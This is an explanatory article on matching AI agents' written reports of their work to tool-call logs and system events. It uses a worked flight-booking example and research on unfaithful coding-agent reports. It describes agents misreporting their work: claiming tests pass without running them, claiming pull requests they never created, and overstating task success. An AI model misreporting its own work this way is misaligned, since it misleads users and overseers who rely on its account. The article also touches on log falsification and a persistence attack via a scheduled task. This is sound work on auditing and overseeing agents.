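# Matching an AI agent's account of its actions to low-level system events

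## The report, the tool-call log and the system events

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. It searches a website, runs a command or edits a file, and reads the result before choosing the next call. When it finishes, it writes the user a short message, called the agent report, about what it did and what resulted, such as "booked the flight" or "fixed the bug". The computers it used keep their own records in different terms, such as an HTTP request (a message to a web server) with a status code, the start of a process, or a write to a file. Matching the two means finding the recorded events that each statement in the report refers to and deciding whether they support it.

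Matching an agent's report to system events is worth automating because people rely on the report and have little time to read anything else. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they annotated. Reading the full record instead is slow. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the median report contained four claims and the median session contained 59 tool calls, each of which could trigger many lower-level events.

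### Three records of one piece of work

The model writes the report, and nothing ensures that it matches what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort the report's checkable statements, called claims, into three types: action claims ("I ran the tests"), non-action claims ("I did not modify the config") and outcome claims ("the bug is fixed"). In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands it had run were text searches over the test files. In another, it reported that it had committed a merge, and it had run the merge, commit and push commands.

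Those commands come from the tool-call log, the list of calls with their arguments and results. This log is written by the harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out the model's calls, and not by the model, which makes it a useful check on the report. But the log can be incomplete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness is the only writer of the record. They also ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, while recording the traffic between harness and model outside the harness. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent's saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. For instance, when the model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. The refused calls never ran, so the record omitted attempts but not effects. Still, the saved files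 looked complete, and a reader had no way to tell that anything was missing.

A larger gap in the tool-call log is that it records a shell command as one entry, whatever the command goes on to do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, traced an agent's command `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which looks like a routine check of a project's dependencies. The trace ran to 165 KB and covered three processes and 353 facts about files. The script had read a file of credentials and tried to open network connections. The paper also describes two workspaces in which an agent issues the same command, `make clean && make`, and the tool-call log records the same arguments. The command deletes old build files in one workspace but deletes the source code and the repository's history in the other, because that project's Makefile defines "clean" differently.

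Only the low-level events show what a command did. The operating system, a web server or a mail gateway records them, generally with no information that an agent is involved. These events don't record the command's purpose. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the instruction "find and fix the bug in the authentication module", which appears at this level as calls that open files, the start of a compiler and the start of a Python process for the tests. The paper points out that nobody can tell from such events alone whether an agent is writing a data analysis script or has been hijacked and is writing a malicious one. What the events show also depends on where they are recorded. The operating system on the user's machine normally records a booking as a connection and some encrypted bytes, whereas the airline's server records an order.

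*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that neither the tool-call log nor the system events record in full. An attacker gets an agent to install an hourly scheduled task. An hour later the system's scheduler starts a shell, which connects to the attacker's machine. The tool-call log contains the installation and nothing after it. The system events include the shell and the connection but not the request that led to them. Ideally, the two records would be joined. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging happens inside the agent's own runtime, where context is rich. A smaller group of systems observes from outside, at gateways or in the kernel, and then has to work out which agent activity each event belongs to. Only a few systems combine the two approaches.

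### Terms from process mining

Companies faced this problem before AI agents existed. In process mining, analysts use the records left by an organisation's information systems to study how work actually runs there. One branch, process discovery, builds a model of the process from those records. Another, conformance checking, compares the records with a model of how the process should run and identifies the steps that deviate.

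Records often use different units from the people who do the work, though most of these methods assume that the two match. *Event abstraction in process mining* (van Zelst, Mannhardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an office that handles compensation requests for concert tickets. The software records the step that staff call "register request" as three events: `reg_act_start`, `opsi_pp_open` and `reg_act_end`. The step's cost of 50 is split over two of these events as 15 and 35, and the employee, Barbara, appears only as a code. Process discovery on a log like this produces diagrams too tangled to read. Conformance checking hardly works, since a model that contains "register request" has nothing to compare with `opsi_pp_open`. Event abstraction was developed to solve this problem by turning a sequence of low-level events into a shorter sequence of activities. The table gives the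 basic terms, with examples from the same office.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One record made by a system | `opsi_pp_open`, 30 July 2019, 11:02 |
| Activity | A unit of work at the level people talk about | Registering a request |
| Activity class | A kind of activity that may occur in any case | "Register request" in general |
| Activity instance | One actual performance of it | Barbara's registration of request 12373 |
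| Case | One run of the process | Request 12373 |
| Trace | The ordered events of one case | All events numbered 12373, by time |
| Event log | The collected events of many cases | The office's whole file |

The difference between a class of action and an instance of it matters when an agent does the same kind of thing more than once. "I ran the tests" describes a class, but the log may contain five instances, four of which failed.

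*AgentLTL* (2026) applies conformance checking to agents by treating tool calls as typed events and checking their order against written rules. Checking a report is slightly different, because a process model comes before the work and usually permits many ways of doing it, while a report comes afterwards, describes a single run, and can leave out most of what happened without being false.

### A booked flight

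Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. The agent reports, "I compared fares, booked the 9:40 flight, emailed you the itinerary and left your saved card unchanged." The log records only each web request's method, path and status code. GET fetches data, POST usually creates an item and PUT replaces one. A status code of 200 means success, and 201 means the server created a new item.

| Event | Record | Plain reading |
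|---|---|---|
| e1 | `GET /search` 200 | Searched for flights |
| e2 | `GET /offers/17` 200 | Opened offer 17 |
| e3 | `GET /offers/22` 200 | Opened offer 22 |
| e4 | `POST /orders` 201 | Created an order |
| e5 | `PUT /profile/payment-method` 200 | Wrote to the saved payment method |
| e6 | `GET /orders/881` 200 | Opened order 881 |
| e7 | Local write of `itinerary.pdf` | Saved a file |

There is no mail event. In the terms above, the user's request is the case and e1 to e7 are its trace. The report contains three action claims and one non-action claim, about the card. A checker can give each claim one of four verdicts.

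The claim about comparing fares is *supported*, meaning that the record shows it. The agent searched and then opened two offers, which is what comparing fares looks like from the server's side. If the agent weighed one price against the other, it did so in the model, where no server could log it.

The card claim is *contradicted*, because the agent wrote to the saved payment method and the server accepted the write. This verdict takes "left unchanged" to mean that the agent did not write to the card at all. If it means only that the card is the same as before, the verdict needs more evidence, since the PUT may have sent back the card already stored and nobody can rule that out without the request body.

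"Booked the 9:40 flight" is *unresolved*, because the record is too incomplete or ambiguous to decide. Event e4 shows an order, so the weaker claim "booked a flight" would probably pass. But the log contains no departure time and no link between order 881 and either offer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a call logged without its arguments as covered but not recoverable. It also proves that if a log lacks a field that a rule needs, whether the rule was followed is undecidable from that log, however many events it contains. More lines of method, path and status would therefore not show which flight the agent booked.

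The remaining claim is about the email. Event e7 shows that the agent saved an itinerary, but not that it emailed the file. The seven lines do not contain the information needed to tell whether the claim is *unsupported* or merely unresolved.

### When a missing event counts as evidence

A claim is unsupported when a record that is complete for that kind of event contains no evidence for it. Completeness matters because many programs send mail over SMTP rather than HTTP, so a perfect log of web requests could miss every message the agent sent. If the checker has only that log, the agent's claim to have sent an email stays unresolved. The claim is unsupported if the checker also has an intact log for the period from a mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through, and that log contains no such message.

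Zhao and colleagues (2026) include the same condition in a definition in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and apply it to constructed records. In their example, a firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, and an authorization server logs the approvals. For one email, the server's log is complete and contains no approval, so the email broke the rule. Another email also has no recorded approval, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues call this case undecidable because the absence "is in the record and may not be in the world".

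Zhao and colleagues use three verdicts and count a missing record in a complete log as a contradiction. This is logically correct, because if the gateway records every message and has none from the agent, the agent sent none. A separate "unsupported" verdict is still useful because the two findings can fail in different ways. The contradiction rests on e5, which anyone can point to, while the finding about the missing email depends on the assurance that the gateway records every message.

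That assurance is hard to get. A hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, can expose later edits to a log but not events that were never logged. In 28 runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own record as it wrote it, and the hash chain verified every time. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines a component that sits between agent and tools, approves each call and logs the decision. If the component approves a call and then loses the entry, the action runs without evidence. If it logs an approval that never reaches the agent, the log lists an action that may never have run. The practical test is to compare the log with a second record kept by another writer. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway's record shows four.

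The evidence requirements are reversed for claims that the agent did not do something. A single event such as e5 is enough to contradict "left your saved card unchanged", even if the log is missing many other events. If e5 were absent, the checker would need a complete log of every route by which the agent could change the card to support the claim.

Some checkers don't distinguish between a false claim and one they can't check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) rejects a claim that an agent emailed a report because the cited source cannot be retrieved, and it counts any criterion still open at the end as unmet. This is reasonable for grading, where the agent has to prove its case, but a user who wants to know what happened can't tell whether there was no such email or the checker had no access to the mail log. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) gives each claim two labels, one for whether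 the agent's trace supports it and one for whether it is true. The two labels can also differ in the flight example, because many airlines email an itinerary with every order and the user may well find one in the inbox even though the agent sent nothing.

### The steps of matching

*LEDGER* (2026) represents an agent session as a graph, so a reviewer can start from a claim, follow links to the actions behind it and open the underlying source records. Building those links automatically takes several steps. At each step, a matcher, which may be a fixed rule, a program or a language model, has to decide which items belong together.

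1. Split the report into claims and note the type of each. The flight report gives four.
2. Link the system events to the agent step that caused them, and set aside those that other programs caused.
3. Group the linked events into named activities, so that e1, e2 and e3 become "compare fares".
4. Lay the claims beside the activities in order and mark what appears on one side only: here the email in the report, and the write to the payment method in the log.
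5. Deal with events that have more than one reading, such as e5, and leave the claim unresolved where the evidence cannot choose between them.
6. Check outcomes against the state of the world. A claim that the user has a seat on the 9:40 flight needs an answer from the airline about order 881, because a status code of 201 shows only that the server created an order.

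## Splitting a report into claims that can be checked

A checker first has to decide which text is the report. Agents write plans, running comments and notes for the next session as well as a closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take the agent's last message in each session, which needs no judgement. But a long session may contain several finished pieces of work, and its last message may only answer a side question. Yang and colleagues define a report as the agent's complete account of its work at one point in the conversation, so a session can contain several. They leave out general explanations of how a tool works, because these don't describe what the agent did. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, also includes any completion summary that the agent wrote into the files it delivered.

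Simple rules for finding claims in this text can be hard to reproduce. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts an agent as having claimed success if one of its last three non-empty messages states success and the final message contains no hedge. After one revision, this rule held up on 18 of 20 further requests. A second, independent implementation of the study's rules closely matched the first on the share of runs that included tests (100% against 99.7%), but matched it less closely on the share that ended with passing tests and a claim of success (56.3% against 61.3%). Some of that gap may come from how the two versions parse test results, but success claims are also harder to find than test commands because agents can word them in many ways.

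### One claim at a time

The flight report splits easily because each of its four phrases describes one thing. For harder text, the most careful method comes from fact-checking. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements. If the source text is true, every extracted claim must be true. Together, the claims must cover everything verifiable in the text and nothing else. Each claim must also keep its meaning when read alone.

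They do not require claims to be as small as possible, because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, one per state, but it could be split further into claims such as "California exists". For agent reports, a practical rule is to split wherever the parts could get different verdicts. "Booked the 9:40 flight" is two claims, since event e4 supports the booking but not the departure time. The parts should stay linked, though. If the agent booked the wrong departure, one part would be supported and the other contradicted, and scoring them separately would make the report look half right even though the traveller has the wrong flight.

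Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, uses a language model to process each sentence in three stages:

1. **Selection** drops sentences with nothing to verify and trims those that mix fact with opinion. "Enjoy your trip!" would go here.
2. **Disambiguation** looks for words with an unclear referent and for grammar that allows two readings. "Updated the config and the handler in staging and production" might mean both files in both places or one in each. The model keeps the sentence if readers who saw the context would probably agree on one reading. Otherwise it sets the whole sentence aside, including any clear parts.
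3. **Decomposition** writes out the separate claims and puts any context it had to infer in brackets, as in "The agent booked the 9:40 flight [on the date the user asked for]".

The brackets are useful because they mark inferred details, which are less reliable than stated ones. If a contradiction depends on a bracketed detail, the checker may have made the error by inferring that detail incorrectly.

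Setting unclear sentences aside works less well for agent reports than for long factual answers, because the shortest reports depend most on context. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the disputed claim was the single word "Done", which referred to the user's request to update a particular pull request (a proposed set of code changes). A splitter needs the user's request as well as the report, because "Done" alone contains nothing to check.

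Leaving context out of a claim can also change the verdict without anyone noticing. Metropolitansky and Larson test for this by writing the fullest version of the claim, collecting evidence for both it and the original, and comparing the results. Suppose an agent reports that it ran the tests. Any test run in the log supports that claim. But if the conversation makes clear that the agent meant "after the last edit", a run from an hour before that edit supports only the short version.

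Language models split ordinary prose well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 general-knowledge answers. One claim misstated its source, 13 made no sense without context, and the model had missed three others. Agent reports are probably harder to split. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract both plans and claims, but they hand-checked the extraction only for plans. Of the 171 planned steps that the model listed, 33 were not in the text. The model sometimes mistook a description of a fix for an intention to make one. The same mistake in a report would turn a remark about how the code works into a claim that the agent did something.

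Splitting by paragraph avoids that risk because it adds nothing the agent didn't write. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's messages into numbered paragraphs and pairs each tool call with its result, to test whether monitoring programs can spot decisions that a user should verify. But paragraphs are too coarse for verdicts. The whole flight report would be one paragraph, and its claims get different verdicts.

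### Evidence for each type of claim

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich have the model label each claim as an action, a non-action or an outcome, and mark it as verifiable if it names a file, a command or a test result. The label determines what kind of record the checker has to look for.

To confirm a claim that an agent took an action, a checker must find an event that performs that action on the right object. One agent reported "Created PR #117", but its log contained only eleven commands that inspected an automated build, followed by reads of workflow files, and no command that creates a pull request. Looking up number 117 on GitHub would not settle whether the agent created it, because the pull request could exist and be someone else's work. Another agent claimed to have posted a review comment on pull request 22, and this matched a single command in its log, `gh pr review 22`.

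An outcome claim needs a check of the result, made after the last change that could affect it. The agent that reported "All tests pass" had no such check, because it had searched the test files but never run them. Even a real test command would not have been enough without its result. In the graphs in *LEDGER*, an action claim mainly needs a "produces" link, which connects an action to the thing it made, and an outcome claim needs a "checked_by" link, which connects a change to a later test of it.

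A claim that an agent did not do something can be checked only against a record that would show the action if it had happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count such a claim as supported when no log entry touches the target it names. Under this rule, a false claim can count as supported when a shell command changes a file without naming it, as `make clean` can, because no entry in the tool-call log mentions the file.

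Some everyday verbs combine two types of claim. "Fixed the bug" means that the agent changed the code and that the bug no longer occurs. "Booked" usually means that the agent placed an order and that the traveller has a seat. A splitter should write out both claims, since the evidence for one may be of little use in checking the other.

### Object, quantity, scope and time

A claim's type narrows the search to one kind of record, but the checker also needs to know which events in that record would count. Zhao and colleagues require a claim to name its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who or what writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds, all before anyone reads the records. They rewrite "a person approves every external email" as the claim that every email with an attachment the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3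 of a written policy. This claim can be checked, but it is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a whole batch. The original wording should stay next to the rewritten claim so that anyone who relied on it can see what changed.

Settling what a claim means first also prevents a checker from choosing whichever reading fits the log. "Left your saved card unchanged" has two readings, and the checker should use the one the user would likely understand, regardless of what event e5 shows. The table gives the meanings settled this way for the flight report and adds the outcome implied by "booked".

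| Claim | Type | Object | Quantity and scope | Time | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared fares | Action | Fares for the requested trip | At least two offers | Before the order | Requests that opened two or more offers |
| Booked the 9:40 flight | Action | The 9:40 departure on the requested date | One booking | During the session | An order that identifies that flight |
| Emailed the itinerary | Action | This booking's itinerary, sent to the user | One message | After the order | A mail record with recipient and contents |
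| Left the saved card unchanged | Non-action | The saved payment method | Every route by which the agent could change it | The whole session | A complete record of writes that contains none to the card |
| The user has a seat | Outcome | A seat on the 9:40 flight | One passenger | When the agent reports | The airline's current answer about order 881 |

Even exact quantities can be hard to check against a tool-call log, because the log may not list the items being counted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports of "modified 39 files" and "added 62 new tests" in sessions whose logs showed a few writes and a commit. One command can change many files, so a checker would need a record of the file changes.

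The timing of an edit matters because a claim may be true of a version that the user never receives. In one *AgentSWE* run, an agent worked on a program for several rounds, and the version from round three became the final one because it scored best. The agent's report described safer file writing and better input handling in one file, but the agent had made those changes in round four. The delivered file was identical to the one it had started with. A checker that only searched the log for the edits would have found them and passed the report.

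### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich applied claim extraction to SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The release they used contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

Their pipeline compares three records from each session: the plan the agent stated, the tool calls it made and its final report. The plan comes from task lists and from messages before the last tool call with phrases such as "I'll" or "next". To make the three comparable, the pipeline gives every planned step, tool call and claim one of six action types:

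- READ: inspecting files or searching
- WRITE: creating or editing files
- EXECUTE: running commands, tests or builds
- NETWORK: fetching something from another computer
- ORCHESTRATE: managing task lists or other agents
- OTHER: everything else

The type of a tool call follows from the tool's name and the command, while the type of a plan or claim follows from cue words in the text.

The extraction produced 20,641 claims, including 12,831 action claims (about 63%), 6,561 outcome claims (32%) and 1,075 non-action claims (5%). These three counts add up to 20,467. Another five claims were discarded as misclassified plans, and the paper does not explain the remaining 169. So about a third of the agents' claims were about results, which a list of tool calls often cannot confirm.

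The pipeline then matches claims to tool calls. If a claim names a file or command, it goes to the first log entry that contains that name. A language model decides most of the rest. Rules settled 45.2% of the verdicts and the model 52.8%. *Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim ÷ all actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, agents' reports left out a mean of 90.6% of their actions (median 94.9%), which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as mentioning about one action in eleven. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so sparse reports are normal and not much of a warning sign.

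They also measured *recoverability*. A model read only the report and listed the types of action the report implied. It was instructed not to add steps just because an agent would plausibly have taken them. The F1 score combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of the log that they covered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean was 0.202 and the median was 0.143.

### Why omission comes out so high

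The omission figure is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because the method lets each claim match at most one action. At the medians of four claims and 59 actions, even a perfect report leaves 55 actions unmatched, so omission cannot fall below 55/59, or about 0.93. Matching three of the 59 actions would give the observed median of 0.949. The mean is a little lower because some sessions were short.

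Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that the figure partly reflects length, and write that a report referencing every action "would be as long as the log". That is true only under their matching rule. If an agent makes twenty edits and reports "I updated every caller of the function", the sentence refers to all twenty, but the rule counts one and treats the other nineteen as omitted.

In the flight example, omission depends on how many events "compared fares" covers, even when the report and the log stay the same. The log has seven events, and "booked the 9:40 flight" matches the order, e4. If "compared fares" matches only the search, e1, five events remain unmatched and omission is 5/7, or 0.71. If it also covers the two offers, e2 and e3, three events remain and omission is 3/7, or 0.43.

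Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call their estimate of omission conservative because the model that matched the harder claims to actions tended to favour the agent, and extra matches can only lower the estimate. But allowing only one action per claim raises the estimate, and for reports that summarise repeated work, this increase could easily be larger than the reduction from extra matches.

Recoverability has a similar ceiling. If a reader lists four actions and all four are right, F1 against a log of 59 actions is 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or about 0.13. A median of 0.143 is close to what a short, accurate list would score. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reject a ratio of this form for another measure for this reason, but the recoverability score still uses it. The instruction not to fill in likely steps lowers the score further because it excludes steps a developer would infer, such as opening and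 editing files when an agent reports that it resolved a merge conflict.

The study shows that reports rarely name actions one by one, but not that they leave out nine-tenths of what a user would want to know. The omission rate also gives every event equal weight. In the flight log, e5 (the write to the payment method) counts as much as e6 (opening the finished order), although a user would care far more about e5. An omission rate for only the 1,148 commands the study identified as hard to undo, such as forced pushes and recursive deletes, would be more informative.

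An agent should not aim for the fewest possible false claims, since a blank report has none. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that an evaluation that rewards only the absence of false claims rewards leaving things out. They suggest comparing overstated, accurate and over-cautious reports of the same work.

### Reports that follow the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report resembles what the agent did or what it had said it would do. They compare sequences of action types using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a report R and another sequence X, *containment* is the share of the report found in X in this way:

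C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) ÷ length of R

With P for the plan and L for the log, the *repair index*, C(R, P) − C(R, L), is positive when the report R fits the plan better than the log. A related measure, *divergence*, is 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ length of P and rises as the agent departs from its plan.

Suppose an agent plans READ, WRITE, EXECUTE. It does READ, READ, WRITE, NETWORK, so it never runs the tests. It then reports that it updated the handler and ran the tests, which is WRITE, EXECUTE. The plan contains all of the reported actions and the log contains half of them, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

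In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the index tended to rise as agents diverged from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55), meaning that their reports moved closer to the plan relative to the log. The slope barely changed after controlling for the lengths of the three sequences. When agents followed their plans exactly, the median index was negative, meaning that the reports fitted the log better.

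This pattern would be worrying, because the report would be least reliable when the user most needed it, but the labelling could produce some of it. Types in plans and reports come from cue words, while types in the log come from tool names and commands. An agent might plan to check a config file, do so by running a short script, and report that it checked the file. The plan and report would be labelled READ and the log EXECUTE, so divergence and the repair index would both be 1, even though the agent did what it planned and reported it correctly. Controlling for length doesn't remove this error. Hand-labelling a sample of sessions, with one rule for all three records, would show how much of the correlation remains.

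It is also uncertain what counts as the plan. In the 535 sessions with both a task list and a plan in prose, the two agreed at an F1 of only 0.275. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pool the two, and note that using either alone would give different divergence values. They make no claim about intent, since an agent might use its plan as an outline for its summary.

### What is wrong with unfaithful claims

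Yang and colleagues studied agents' claims about their own work, and call a claim *unfaithful* if it is false or goes beyond what the records establish. Their examples come from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes where a developer corrected or objected to an agent. In 22.58% of 16,118 such episodes, the agent misreported its own work.

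Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these annotations and found the original reports. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. Two authors compared each claim with the session's records and sorted the errors into categories. They classified 339 and left 56 unresolved because the records did not show the state of the work. The two coders agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757 (zero is chance and one is perfect).

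| Category | Claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Quantities (11), action history (13), check results (21) | The agent reported that pending to-dos went from 6 to 14. There were ten. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong source (3), wrong object (13), wrong version (12) | The agent said a fix was "already on that PR", which had merged over an hour before the fix existed. |
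| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Incomplete work (110), conditions not handled (71), intermediate result taken as proof (56) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a contributor's copy. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes (25), incorrect rules (17) | The agent stated that an audio function carried no sound. An earlier assessment had said only that it might not. |

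The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories.

Only 13 of the 339 claims were wrong about whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. In most of the others, the agent had done real work but misstated the number, the object, the version or the scope of the result. In the "Done" case, the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch. A matcher that only looks for an event of the right kind would accept most such claims, so the splitter has to record these details as well as the verb.

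### How selection affects the shares

The 69.3% for overstated success comes only from cases where the user noticed the problem, objected in the conversation and got an admission from the agent, so it doesn't estimate how often agents make that error. Users are much more likely to notice that a program still crashes than that an agent never ran the code checker it mentioned, or that it named the wrong cause for a bug that is now gone. The sample therefore probably contains too many overstated claims of success and too few false accounts of the process. Yang and colleagues say that selection may have changed the frequencies, but they don't say in which direction.

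Two later steps add further bias. Tang and colleagues saw only objections made in the conversation, so they missed errors that developers fixed by hand without comment. The 56 unresolved claims dropped out because of poor records, which favours well-documented problems. Agents may also apologise for things they got right, but their admissions are less of a concern because Yang and colleagues also checked each claim against the records.

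Overstated success still seems to be a real pattern when detecting it doesn't depend on someone objecting. In *AgentSWE*, the auditors compared agents' final reports with the recorded actions, delivered files and feedback, and found contradictions in six of the 42 reports on building new agents. Four of the six said that code worked or had passed verification, when the code, or the part in question, had never run in its final form. This audit looked for false claims of completion, so it can't show how common the other categories are.

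### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim

To measure how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions, whether or not they contained a complaint, and took one report from each where they could. They removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. One author labelled the claims in each report against the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). The true share may be higher because they did not count claims they could not resolve against a report.

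The rate per claim is much lower than the rate per report. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, for a total of at least 319. When Yang and colleagues later tested an automatic detector, they used 409 of the sampled reports, which averaged about 5.8 clearly labelled claims each. At that rate, the 435 reports would contain about 2,500 claims, and roughly one in eight would be unfaithful. The 57 reports with three or more unfaithful claims account for over half of the unfaithful claims.

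The 37% also depends on a strict standard, which treats a claim as unfaithful if it goes beyond what the agent's records establish, even if it turns out to be true. *AgentSWE* counts a report only when the records contradict it, and finds this in six of 42 reports on building agents and three of 19 on improving them, about 15% overall. The tasks also differ, so the standard can't explain the whole gap. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion, and none were among the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

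Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 35.3% of claims unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from this figure because the model used to produce it agreed poorly with hand coding. Although the figure seems to confirm the other study's result, it counts claims rather than reports. The two studies are also not independent, since both use SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers chose to publish. Neither study covers agents that book flights or send email. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a collection outside coding and examined GUI-Odyssey, a dataset of steps in graphical interfaces, but it had no reports to split. It stores each step as an action type with screen coordinates and contains no text written by an agent.

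## Linking system events to the agent step that caused them

A system event counts as evidence about an agent's claim only if the agent caused it. Other programs on the same machine also write files and open connections while the agent works, so a checker first has to check whether an event came from the agent's run. It then has to find the tool call that caused the event, because the event doesn't include the call's command and arguments, and matching it to the wrong call would give the wrong explanation.

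### Identifiers that travel with each call

The most direct way to link an event to a tool call is for the software to record the link as the work happens. Distributed tracing, which companies use to follow a user's request through many servers, works like this. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, divides the work into spans, each of which covers one timed operation. As OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains, when service A calls service B, A sends two identifiers with the call: a trace ID for the whole request and a span ID for A's current operation. B then opens its own span with the same trace ID and records A's span as its parent. Between web services, the identifiers travel in a header named `traceparent`:

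`00-a0892f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-f03067aa0ba902b7-01`

The four fields of a W3C `traceparent` header are, in order, a version number, the trace ID, the parent span's ID and flags. Anyone who collects the spans can follow the parent IDs back to the call that started the work, without guessing from timing.

Some agent harnesses produce these records too. According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, Claude Code can open a span for each turn of a conversation, with child spans for every model request and tool call. If a command the agent runs records its own spans, they appear under the span for that command's execution. In a worked example from the Kubernetes project, whose software manages fleets of servers, an agent asks a tool to delete a customer's data, and a gateway refuses with status 403. The gateway's span has the agent's trace ID and lists the agent's call as its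 parent, so a checker could link the refusal to that exact call and contradict a report that the data was deleted.

### Where the identifiers stop

A header travels over the network, so a command that an agent starts on its own machine doesn't receive one. Claude Code instead puts the identifiers in `TRACEPARENT`, an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts). OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* now marks this method as stable, but leaves it to each application to pass the variable on.

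The variable helps only if the program reads it. In the earlier example of `make clean && make`, the build tool and the scripts it starts would inherit the identifier but not use it. An outside observer could in principle tie even these programs to their tool call by reading the variable from each process's environment. One drawback of this approach is that environments often contain passwords and access keys. The papers on AgentSight and AgentLoupe, the two agent monitors discussed below, do not describe this step.

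Tracing is harder to extend to other companies' servers. Claude Code adds the header to requests to Anthropic's own model service and to tool servers reached over HTTP, but Anthropic does not send it to third-party providers. OpenTelemetry advises caution about both sending and accepting trace IDs, since they can reveal how a company's systems work and outsiders can forge incoming ones. In the flight example, the airline's log would therefore probably contain no identifier from the agent. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) finds a similar gap in ordinary audit logs, which record the local actor behind each event but no lasting identifier for the delegation. The airline would record the traveller's account whether the traveller or the agent was using it.

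A missing span is weak evidence that nothing happened. Claude Code sends spans in batches, every five seconds by default, and loses any unsent ones if the process is killed. By default, it also leaves out file paths and shell commands, so a span may show that the agent ran a command but not which one.

Identifiers get lost even when one company controls every service. Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Backstitch*, studied a large video platform and found that 673 of 1,133 services dropped the identifiers somewhere, typically where a program queued work for another part of itself. The requests still succeeded, so no test failed. Of 1,088 calls the team inspected that seemed to have no parent, only 15.6% were parts of a user's request that had lost their identifiers. Another 53.3% did not come from a user's request or ran separately on purpose, and the rest mostly reflected configuration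 problems or helper processes. A checker therefore can't tell from a missing parent alone whether the agent caused an event.

Copying the identifier everywhere would not solve this. Dang and colleagues point out that a batch job may serve several requests at once, so it has no single parent, and a copied identifier would falsely indicate one.

### Giving each run its own machine

Programs that keep no trace records must be observed from outside. The simplest way is to run each agent session alone in a container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own processes, and attribute everything that happens inside it to the agent. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, attached the tracing tool `strace` to the first process in each container and had it follow every later process. To test the separation, they ran 30 sessions,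 three at a time, with a different tag in each. None of the 8,240 recorded events had a tag from another session.

That is a strong result, but only for identifying which run an event belongs to. It also doesn't cover agents that run directly on a shared machine, agents already running when tracing starts, or agents inside code editors and desktop applications. Many people use coding agents in these ways.

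*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives each run its own small virtual machine. It starts recording after the last setup step and stops before the results are copied out, so that installing software doesn't look like the agent's work. Its summary links each command, file and network host to the run as a whole rather than to a particular tool call.

### Inferring the step from outside

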